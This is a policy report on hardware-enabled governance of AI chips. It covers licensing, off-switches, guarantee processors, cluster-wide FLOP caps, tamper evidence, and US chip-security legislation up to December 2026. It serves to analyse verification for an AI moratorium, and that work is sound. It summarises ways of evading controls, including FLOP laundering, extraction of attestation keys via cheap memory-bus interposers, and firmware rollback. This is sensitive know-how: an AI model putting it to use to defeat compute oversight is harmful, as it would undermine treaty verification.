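The main advantage is redundancy. If an attacker can disable one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of disabling all 10,000 blocks without damage is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker's real odds could be better, because a method that works on one block may work on all of them, and a chip with a few damaged parts may still be useful. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several types of block, including some that do not use cryptography.

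Issuing the licences may be harder than finding room for the blocks. One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences per block per day. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would then need 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. After a power cut, the 29,000-chip cluster would need 290 million licences before it could fully restart. The authoriser's computers would have to be extremely reliable, or honest owners' chips would often sit idle.

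Like a firmware licence, the off-switches can block all use of a chip but can't detect what a licensed chip is being used for. They also exist only as a design, and Ansari groups them with the on-chip metering proposals that still lack working prototypes.

### FlexHEG and the guarantee processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would replace the simple meter with a small computer that can apply more complicated rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. All data and instructions pass through it, so it can inspect, encrypt or block them. A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone tries to open it, the enclosure erases the processors' secret keys and, in some versions, destroys the AI chip.

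The rules are software, and whoever has authority over a chip, which might be its owner or a group of states depending on the agreement, could update them. For example, a rule could require a licence only for very large jobs, or stop any training run that passed a FLOP limit. A chip could therefore keep serving customers during a moratorium, which it could not do if governments withheld its licence.

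To apply such rules, the guarantee processor needs information about what the AI chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne favour having the developer's software report each operation as it happens, such as multiplying two matrices held in particular parts of memory. The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the work and compare the answers. Because it would check only a sample, it could be much slower than the AI chip. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 main processing units, so a guarantee processor with 1/192 of the chip's computing power could check one of them continuously.

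It is harder to judge the whole job from a list of matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne expect counting linked chips and total FLOP to be relatively straightforward, but they list checks for model training and reinforcement learning as later work.

Encrypting the traffic is probably the largest continuous cost. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second:

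share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic encrypted | Bytes per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the rest of the server and the wider network | 128 billion | About 0.5% |
| NVLink, to nearby AI chips | 900 billion | About 3% |
| The chip's own high-bandwidth memory | 3,000 billion | About 11% |

Specialised circuits would do most of this work, so the percentages indicate the extra hardware and energy needed and don't directly measure slowdown. They are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept a 1–2% rise in costs ordinarily and 5% if regulations required it, so encrypting NVLink may be affordable but encrypting memory probably isn't. Memory inside the enclosure would not need encryption. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to go through another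 processor.

One cheaper approach would put the guarantee processor in the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Owners can replace these cards without a redesign of the AI chip. But NVLink traffic between nearby chips doesn't pass through the network card, so the card could not monitor it directly. The card would have to read the chips' memory or treat the whole group as one device.

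Petrie and Aarne expect a retrofit to take two to four years if integration goes smoothly. Building FlexHEG into new chips would take one to four years, and developers would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop using the previous generation for their largest models. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years is a serious problem for anyone who wants a moratorium soon.

Existing prototypes are much simpler than the full design. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne's 2025 report mentions a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. These are useful for checking other readings, but measuring power is much less demanding than controlling the traffic of thousands of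 chips.

### Why a FLOP cap needs to cover the whole cluster

Making every chip stop at 10^26 FLOP would be the simplest rule, but it would not enforce a 10^26 FLOP limit on training runs, because each chip does only a small part of a run. In a run of that size spread over 29,000 H100s for 100 days, each chip does about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. At 40% of its peak speed, a single H100 would take almost 8,000 years to reach 10^26.

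Lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem. With a cap of 10^21 FLOP per chip every 100 days, a developer with 100,000 chips could still do 10^26 FLOP in the 29 days before the chips had to stop, and finish well before the original cluster. To rule out a banned run spread across as many as a million chips, the cap would have to be below 10^20 FLOP. A busy chip would reach that and have to stop in under three days, even if it were only answering customers' questions.

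A per-chip limit can't distinguish a small part of a banned run from the same amount of permitted work. The limit has to apply to all the computation that contributed to one model, and a chip can't calculate that total without data on how much the other chips contributed.

Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a record of past computation to the data that chips exchange:

1. Each chip powers off for long enough to clear its memory, and its guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
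2. The guarantee processor keeps a list showing how much computation each chip has done that could have affected the data it now holds.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor sends the list with it.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is on both lists, it keeps the higher figure.
5. When the figures on the list add up to the limit, the guarantee processor stops its chip.

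Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. Chip A's list shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip B, a correct total of 3,000. If each chip kept only one running total, chip A would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 from chip B and get 5,000.

With these lists, all 29,000 chips in the example would stop after about 100 days, although none would have done more than 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If the developer doubled the number of chips, all of them would stop after 50 days. The lists are small enough to be practical. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

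A developer could still try to reset the count by saving the weights after 9 × 10^25 FLOP, turning off the chips, and loading the weights again as if they were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering. They suggest that an auditor inspect data before it enters the cluster and sign a fingerprint of it for the guarantee processor to check. Small amounts could enter without inspection as long as the system kept a running total.

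Petrie and Aarne's alternative is to require that outside data be at least three months old, so that a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP in runs of 10^26 would have to wait between runs. They count ten waits, or 30 months, but ten runs have only nine gaps and so need at least 27 months. Without the delay, a cluster of 290,000 H100s could do the whole 10^27 in 100 days. But a developer could still reach twice the 10^26 limit after a single wait, so a moratorium would need the inspections as well.

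Inspection would also affect honest companies, because a large group of linked chips serving customers would reach 10^26 FLOP and have to restart to clear its count. Restarting is harmless if the model the chips reload has an approved history, so the auditor needs a reliable record of where every large model came from, including models that developers trained before their chips had guarantee processors.

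### Limiting the links between chips

Ordinary training sends so much data between groups of chips that a regulator could block large runs by keeping the links between groups slow. Chips would communicate at full speed only within a small group, often called a pod. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set" version, in which the manufacturer decides which chips belong to each pod, and an adjustable version, in which chips check one another's identities and a regulator can change how many may connect.

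A pod of 128 H100s at 40% of peak speed would take about 62 years to do 10^26 FLOP. If pods could not work together, the limit would stop a run of that size without anyone having to count operations or inspect a model. Inference would be largely unaffected, because the pod would have about 10 terabytes of memory, enough in principle to hold the weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers.

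The cap would hinder permitted training much more. In 100 days the pod could do only 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.5% of the legal limit. A developer with permission for a 10^25 FLOP run would need a pod of about 2,900 chips to finish it in that time. Ten such pods would be enough for a banned run if their owner could link them. An adjustable cap would let the regulator approve larger pods case by case, but it would give attackers another control to target.

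Linking pods is becoming easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which distributed training achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. Over 100 days, a connection of 10 megabits per second could carry the full 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model only about 77 times. If each exchange needed a hundredth as much data, the same connection could carry about 7,700. A 10^26 FLOP run would probably involve a larger model and therefore fewer exchanges, but a bandwidth limit that looks safe today could still become too loose without any change to the chips.

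An attacker may also need to tamper with only a small share of the devices. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a compromised device in each pod could combine the pod's results and pass them to the other pods. Dividing 29,000 chips into pods of 128 gives 227 pods, so the attacker might have to break into only a few hundred devices, whereas a licensing system could force it to break into all 29,000.

Data-centre operators could apply a crude version of this limit now by installing slow cables between pods and letting inspectors check them. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take less than a year. Limits inside the chips would probably take several years, and O'Gara and colleagues list basic questions that remain open, such as how to replace a broken chip in a fixed pod. Because distributed training keeps improving, Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend bandwidth limits only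 alongside a way to track total computation.

### Who holds the keys

The main objection to all these designs is that a government able to stop dangerous training could also stop a rival's hospitals, banks or armed forces from using AI. The threat alone might give it an advantage in a trade dispute. A hacker who took over the system could do similar damage. Nvidia has publicly opposed building kill switches into its chips. If the United States alone issued licences for American-designed chips, other countries would have good reason to buy chips elsewhere, which would make a moratorium harder to enforce.

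One reply is that these licences lapse by default, so they do not involve a remote off command. Petrie chose this design because no signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet. The design also prevents a hacker from shutting down every chip at once by breaking into one server. In FlexHEG, Petrie and colleagues keep the mechanism that destroys a tampered chip separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely.

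However, refusing to renew a licence has the same effect as an off command, only later. The delay gives the owner time to protest or prepare, but a longer delay weakens the moratorium, since 90-day licences would let a cheat nearly finish the example run. Embedded off-switches may remove the delay, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. A state that withheld licences and then caused a power cut could stop a data centre immediately.

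Several states could share control of the keys. Petrie and Aarne describe a system in which a chip accepts an update only if a set number of authorised parties have signed it, and licences could work the same way. If *n* parties hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block it by refusing to sign. The table gives the numbers for five states.

| Signatures needed | States that can issue a licence | States that can block one |
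|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any one | All five together |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 of 5 | All five together | Any one |

If five states held signing keys and one signature were enough, any of them could license its own banned run. Requiring all five signatures would let any state shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign. With three signatures required, no state could do either alone, but three allied states could license their own chips and refuse licences to the other two. Shared keys protect a state only if it trusts enough of the other key holders, and two rival blocs might not agree on who should hold the fifth key.

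Sharing the licence keys would also be pointless if one company could replace the firmware that checks them. Petrie warns that anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could make modified firmware look genuine. If Nvidia's chips used a firmware licence, Nvidia would still hold that key and would have to obey US law. The states would therefore need joint control over firmware updates as well.

A thief with enough keys could license any chip, while an attacker who destroyed the keys could leave every chip without a licence. Petrie recommends keeping secure backups in several places, which makes loss less likely but gives thieves more targets. Embedded off-switches would make a theft especially hard to repair, because their public keys are part of the circuit and nobody can change them after manufacture. Petrie also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, which would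 limit the damage from a theft.

An open design would let every country check the hardware for hidden controls. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that openness may not satisfy suspicious governments, since a published design can contain subtle weaknesses. They point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest having rival states design the system together and justify each choice.

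If countries could not agree on one design, each of two blocs could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only when both gave the same answer. This would make it hard for either bloc to hide a way around the rules, but either could shut the chip down by making its processor give a different answer. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority, but this again requires a third supplier that both blocs trust. Open designs and duplicate processors can expose hidden controls, but countries would still have to decide who should have the legitimate ones.

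A more promising reply is to limit the effects of a lapsed licence or update. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that chips could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size, instead of switching off. Hospitals and banks could then keep running their existing models during a dispute, if the models fitted on a permitted cluster, and no state could use the system to shut down a rival's economy. For a moratorium, this is better than a complete shutdown because the basic rules would still block large training runs.

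The states would have to agree on those rules before anyone made the chips. If they set the maximum cluster size too high, a cheat could let its licences lapse and combine several permitted clusters. If they set it too low, losing a licence would do almost as much harm as having the chips switched off. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a permanent fallback makes security flaws permanent. If someone found a way around the basic rules, nobody could fix it without the chip owners' cooperation.

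## Resistance to tampering

All the mechanisms described so far run on chips that the suspected party keeps in its own buildings, where it can work on them for months unobserved. If that party is a government, it may also have laboratories that can take a chip apart layer by layer.

Chip makers designed today's security features for a different purpose, protecting a cloud customer's data from other customers and from the cloud company's own software. They assumed that the building would be secure. Tee and Happel, citing a 2025 Nvidia white paper, note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that the security features of the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack."

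### Companies, criminals and states

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" means little until we say who is doing the tampering, and sorts attackers by their resources.

Ordinary companies that wanted to avoid licence fees or reporting would mostly attack software, for example by changing poorly protected firmware or exploiting a flaw in how a chip checks its licence. Signed firmware and a hardware root of trust can stop most of these attacks if chip makers use them properly. A company also has to worry about courts, suppliers and its own employees, so it may be enough to make cheating less attractive than complying.

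Criminal groups and other well-funded private attackers may work in countries where the authorities leave them alone. They can buy equipment that extracts keys from a chip or induces errors in its security checks. Ansari expects them to use it on selected chips, not on thousands. They may not need such equipment, since the smugglers in the alleged Super Micro scheme relied on replica servers and a hair dryer.

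States can edit a chip's circuits, probe its wiring and reverse-engineer its whole design. Ansari is reassured mainly because these methods do not scale. If a laboratory needed a week to extract one key, it would need about 560 years to extract the 29,000 keys in the example cluster, and even a government with fifty such laboratories would need more than a decade. Ansari is more concerned that a state could alter chips during design or manufacture, because one change could affect a whole production run.

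Tamper resistance is reassuring only if every chip needs its own slow and expensive attack. That stops being true if many chips share a secret or a flaw, or if someone finds a cheap method of attack.

### What a successful attack would undo

The damage depends on what the attacker reaches. The table compares the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | An attacker obtains a key | An attacker alters the firmware | An attacker opens the hardware unnoticed |
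|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location checks | Another device can reply from the approved place | The distance bound holds unless the firmware exposes the key | The attacker may reach the key |
| Usage records | False records carry genuine signatures | The chip signs false readings | The attacker may reach the key or the meter |
| Offline licences | The regulator's stolen key can license any chip | The chip runs without a licence | The attacker may reset the meter |
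| Embedded off-switches | The authoriser's stolen key can license any chip that trusts it | Nothing changes, because the checks are in the circuitry | The attacker still has to disable many blocks |
| Guarantee processor | A fake processor can pass as a real one | The agreed rules no longer apply | The AI chip can run unsupervised |

A cheat who falsifies usage records has to tamper with almost every chip in the training run. Suppose the cheat succeeds with 90% of the 29,000 chips and the other 2,900 keep accurate logs. In a registry of 1 million chips, checking about 1,030 at random would give a verifier a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 2,900. That is ten times as many checks as would be needed if none of the chips had been tampered with, but an international inspectorate could manage it.

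Embedded off-switches do well in the table because they hold no secret and run no firmware. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would leave room for protection against induced errors and leaked secrets. Leaks should matter less here because the blocks hold no secret, but protection against induced errors would still take space. If it tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would use 1.5% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%, which still seems acceptable.

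### The 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that broke trusted execution environments in ordinary Intel and AMD server processors. The attacks made the cheap method look much more realistic. Of these environments, Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are software versions of complete computers.

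| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Up to about $1,000 | Extraction of Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Extraction of Intel attestation keys, and of secret keys from a program that SEV-SNP was protecting |

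Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and at British universities developed Battering RAM. According to SecurityWeek, some of them had broken AMD's protections a year earlier with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded to that earlier attack with software fixes, but KU Leuven says the weakness Battering RAM exploits is in the hardware and has no easy fix. It also says someone with access to a server's motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

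Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University discovered WireTap. They told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen attestation key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code with no protection. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, estimates that the devices used in these two attacks cost $50 to $1,000.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked on older servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended these attacks to current servers and concluded that their attack affects nearly all server-based trusted execution environments on sale. Earlier research had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They also took Intel keys from machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date.

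One of their targets was BuilderNet, a service for the Ethereum blockchain that uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust the people who run its machines. A treaty verifier would rely on hardware for the same reason. The researchers showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract secrets and profit from them without detection.

### Whether the attacks broke Nvidia's attestation

TEE.fail undermined Nvidia's attestation, although the researchers did not report extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. Nvidia's system relies partly on the server's CPU to prove that the software controlling the AI chip is protected. The researchers could forge that proof with a stolen Intel key. They could then pass off a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer as their own, and run AI work without protection while still passing Nvidia's checks.

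This attack threatens a moratorium's usage records more than its timed location checks. A location check should still work if the AI chip itself has to sign each challenge, because a signature from a chip elsewhere would take extra time to arrive. With usage records, a verifier could make sure that every registered chip answered for itself, but it could no longer be confident that the program giving the chip its work was the one the developer had declared.

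Chuang and colleagues could also use a stolen Intel key to sign false reports for any processor, not just the one it came from. A verifier could limit this by recording which key belongs to which server and rejecting all others, so that a cheat would have to attack each server separately. At eight chips per server, the example cluster has about 3,600 servers. Assuming each attack took half a day, twenty technicians could finish in about three months. Ansari's argument that attacks on individual chips don't scale is persuasive for attacks that require microscopes and laboratories, but much less so for those that use a device costing less than a laptop.

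Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attacks as something to fix. Intel said that such physical attacks had been outside the scope of its protection since 2021 and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, though it pointed to an optional mode on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel (2025) kept this position after TEE.fail, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with an update, so the attack is likely to work for years.

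This position is defensible for companies that sell to cloud customers, who usually trust the cloud company to guard its buildings. Some users have responded by checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre before they trust its attestation. That check wouldn't help enforce a moratorium, because the suspected violator would own the data centre.

### Results from 2026

Nvidia has since extended its protection to jobs that run on several AI chips at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the NVLink traffic between the chips, which removes a limitation Ansari reported in April. But a remote verifier still has to check an Intel TDX attestation alongside Nvidia's, and TDX is one of the systems TEE.fail broke. The wider coverage therefore has some value for an export regulator dealing with ordinary companies,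 but much less for a verifier facing a state.

Some attacks may not need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, on extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. Milan dates from 2021, so newer processors may be safe. But a Milan processor derives its attestation keys from that secret, so an attacker who extracts it could probably still produce valid signatures after a firmware update.

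Researchers also found problems with protection against rollback, in which an attacker returns a device to an earlier state. A chip that accepts only signed firmware may accept an old version with a known flaw, because the manufacturer's signature on it is still genuine. Similarly, the owner of a licensed chip might be able to reuse an allowance by restoring an old copy of the meter. The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. The chip compares the firmware or the meter with the counter and rejects anything older.

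*Hello Again* (2026) reports security flaws in the way Intel and AMD use such counters, which they keep in a separate memory chip. The flaw in AMD's design allows an attack even if the memory chip works correctly. The research covered personal computers, and one aim was to guess the PINs that protect Windows accounts, so the result is not direct evidence about AI chips. Still, it suggests that an offline licence should keep its meter and counters inside the AI chip. This would be difficult on existing chips, which have little spare memory of the right kind.

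### Better keys and enclosures

The H100 already keeps its root of trust on the chip, according to ACM Queue. NVIDIA advertises its attestation tools as a way to "establish absolute trust" in a customer's chips, but it claims much less in its own white paper, at least for customers who have physical possession of the chips.

Designers could make keys harder to steal by having each chip derive its key from tiny manufacturing differences in its own circuits, so that no stored copy exists while the chip is off. Ansari notes that this still needs research. Whatever the method, no two chips should share a key, because extracting it from one chip could compromise every chip that used it.

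An enclosure like FlexHEG's erases the keys inside it when someone tries to break in, but it protects more than the keys. Its sensors would need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the server before breaking in.

Erasing the key also alerts the verifier, because a chip without a key can't sign the next location check. A verifier that checked daily would learn of the break within a day, without visiting the site. An innocent fault would look the same, so an inspector would have to examine the chip before it received a new key. False alarms could become expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand failed each year, a registry of 1 million chips would require about twenty such visits a week.

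The 2025 attacks targeted the server's ordinary processor, so an enclosure around only the AI chip and its guarantee processor would not have stopped them. To prevent such attacks, either the enclosure must cover the whole server or the guarantee processor must work without trusting anything outside the enclosure. FlexHEG's designers aim for the second option, but Ansari quotes them as saying that high physical security "could take several years" to achieve.

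### Identifying a chip by its physical traits

Tee and Happel suggest a way to recognise a chip without relying on a secret key. Two chips of the same model are never quite identical, and a suitable program can reveal the differences. The manufacturer would run the program on each chip before sale and record the results as the chip's fingerprint. Later, the verifier would have the chip run the program again and compare the new results with the fingerprint.

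The program starts from a number called a seed and gives a different result for each one. The verifier records the results for many seeds in advance and uses each seed only once, so that an owner can't replay an old result.

The idea was tested on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented online. The program ran ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Eight of each ten runs served as the record and the other two as tests. Comparing a single test run with the record identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and running the program twice and keeping the better match identified it every time. In a further test on eight chips with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

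These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample. The test also only picked the closest match among 24 known chips, and there is always a closest match. A verifier would need to reject a chip that was not on the list, which requires a rule for how close a match must be. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, travels or changes temperature.

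The program's running time is a bigger obstacle to using it for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas a location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip could then be 2,900 km further away (more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan) and still reply on time. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and say the method would need repeated attempts to break it before anyone relied on it.

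A few seconds make no difference when an inspector is standing next to the server, so the inspector could use the fingerprint to confirm that a chip was the one in the registry, whatever the label on its case. Recording one seed for every day of a chip's five-year life, with eight runs per seed, would take about 12 hours and cost about $24 at $2 an hour.

The verifier would still have to protect its database of recorded fingerprints, because anyone who stole it could answer for a chip without having the chip. Keeping the secret in the database is better than keeping it on the chip when the chip is in a rival's building and the database is not. Two rival states could each keep a private list of fingerprints and choose their own seeds.

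### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari concludes that a treaty needs tamper-evident chips, which show when someone has broken them, rather than tamper-resistant chips, which a state could not break. The model is the seals used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put them on containers and equipment and check them on later visits. Any government could break such a seal, but it would expect the inspectors to notice.

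This lowers the standard to something engineers might reach within a few years, and it suits a moratorium whose members have agreed to inspections. However, seals work only if tampering leaves marks. KU Leuven's account of Battering RAM suggests that an attack on an ordinary server may leave none. Inspectors would therefore have to seal servers before the owner could tamper with them, ideally at the factory.

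Even with seals, inspectors may miss some of the damage. If they always recognised a broken seal, the arithmetic would be the same as for random checks of usage logs, and about 102 checks would probably find at least one of 29,000 chips with broken seals in a registry of 1 million. If a skilled state repaired its seals so well that inspectors recognised only one broken seal in twenty, they would need about 2,060 checks. Enough inspections can therefore make up for weak seals, but they can't detect tampering that leaves no evidence.

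Inspectors also have to return in time to stop a training run. If they visited each site at unpredictable moments, on average once every 30 days, they would miss an entire 100-day run only about 4% of the time. But there would be a 19% chance of no visit in the first 50 days, by which time the developer would have done half the training. A broken seal found after the run had finished would be useful evidence, but the developer could already have copied the model.

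The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest after a seal has been broken. Inspectors who find a broken seal on a store of uranium can measure the uranium again to see whether any is missing. If they find a broken seal on a server, all the chips may still be there, but examining them will not show what they computed after the seal broke.

A treaty could deal with broken seals by counting the chip time they leave unexplained. If inspectors check every server once every 90 days, a broken seal on an eight-chip server leaves up to 720 chip-days unaccounted for. A 10^26 FLOP run needs about 2.9 million chip-days, which would take roughly 4,000 broken seals, so a few accidental breaks would be harmless. But a registry of 1 million chips would have 125,000 such servers. If 1% of their seals broke by accident each quarter, the unexplained time would reach 900,000 chip-days, nearly a third of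 what a banned run needs, so the seals would have to be durable as well as hard to forge.

All of this assumes that the evidence from each chip is independent of the others. If every enclosure had the same design, a state that learned to open one without triggering it could open the rest in the same way. Varying the sensors between batches would make this harder. Inspectors could also take away a few chips each year and cut them open to look for alterations. Ansari's review includes a proposed scale of AI audits whose highest level involves short-notice inspections and destructive tests of hardware, but the proposal describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

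A government could also expel the inspectors. That would clearly warn the other members, but tamper-evident chips would keep running, whereas chips with short licences would soon stop. Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for checking compliance among states that stay in an agreement, but it would do little to restrain a state that leaves.

### Hidden functions from the factory

A change made in the factory avoids most of these defences. It breaks no seal, because it is made before anyone applies one, and it costs little more for a million chips than for one. A state could use it to exempt its own chips from the rules, or to monitor or disable a rival's chips.

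The change could also be very small. A hidden circuit of 10,000 transistors would account for only one in 8 million of an H100's transistors. Inspectors could cut open random samples and compare them with the approved design, but checking all 80 billion transistors in a chip is a huge task. This is a good reason to put the security functions in a small, separate processor, which experts could examine much more thoroughly. The samples would be affordable, since if 29,000 processors in a million were altered, destroying about 102 would again probably be enough to include one of them.

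According to the RAND report that Ansari cites, Nvidia builds the H100's root keys into the chip during manufacture. Whoever controls that step could also keep copies of the keys and later sign false reports for any chip. If a chip generated its own key instead, the manufacturer would never need to see it. Inspectors from several states could record the matching public keys at the end of the production line, which would also stop the manufacturer from vouching for chips that did not exist.

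A supplier can't easily prove that its chips have no hidden functions. Nvidia has said, as quoted by 3DTested, "There are no back doors in Nvidia chips. No kill switches. No spyware." A Chinese official has no way to confirm this from the outside, and an American official would have the same problem with a similar statement from Huawei. Suspicion of hidden functions could damage an agreement even if no chip had any, because a state that wanted to avoid inspection could claim that the monitoring hardware was a weapon.

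To remove some of the suspicion, the buyer's government could take apart a randomly chosen half of a delivery of guarantee processors and install the rest. The supplier wouldn't know which processors would be installed, so it couldn't put hidden functions only in those. It could still put the same hidden function in all of them and hope that nobody recognises it. The buyer's protection would then depend on how well its experts understand the design, and a country without an advanced chip industry would have to borrow experts from a state it trusts.

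## United States chip security bills, 2025 to 2026

Congress has come close to requiring one of these mechanisms, location checks on exported AI chips. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, was planning a bill under which regulators would track AI chips after their sale to check that they stayed where their export licences allowed. His bill would also prevent chips from starting without a proper licence. The bill that Congress took up later that month includes the tracking but not the restriction on starting.

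### From Foster's plan to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced a matching *Chip Security Act* (2025) as H.R. 3447, with Foster and six other members from both parties. The provision in the Senate bill closest to Foster's lock is a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

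According to Transformer, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked officials to explore using location checks, including features that chips already have, to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern. The plan did not go as far as requiring the checks, but it allowed the bill's Republican sponsors to present the bill as part of the president's policy.

In August 2025 Huizenga tried unsuccessfully to get the act passed faster by drafting an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which would have added the act to that year's National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone.

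The better-known fight over chips in the 2025 defence bill was about the GAIN AI Act, which people sometimes confuse with the Chip Security Act. The GAIN AI Act, a bill from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chip makers offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. It set no requirements for the chips themselves. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final defence bill, according to Maggie Eastland, who covered the bills for Bloomberg.

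On 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote, but the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page and the *UNANIMOUS* press release from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office both give a recorded vote of 42–0.

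By mid-July, senior senators planned to add the act to the Senate's defence bill, along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). The administration had not yet taken a public position on any of the three. The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

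Support grew in November, after the New York Times reported that US officials suspected that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed is the Singaporean cloud company where Nvidia's checks found far fewer chips than the company had imported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House then backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

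On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three measures in the act. Eastland's sources said that negotiators had made only minimal changes. As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who advocates for the bills, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. Darrell West of Brookings thought President Trump would have to accept almost anything in a defence bill because he wanted its military spending. The main risk was probably a late change to the text. The White House usually lobbies for changes at this stage, and the GAIN AI Act failed that way a year earlier.

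### What changed between the versions

The versions of the Chip Security Act differ considerably, and commentators often quote it without saying which one they mean. The table compares the Senate bill of May 2025, the House committee's substitute of March 2026, and the text Huizenga offered for the House defence bill on 28 June 2026 (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The March column relies on passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) by Rehman, a blogger who favours a treaty to pause AI and has no legal training.

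| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same as in March |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any feasible form of location verification | About four options, including on-site audits and timed signals | Audits, attestations by approved companies, timed signals, or others that Commerce accepts |
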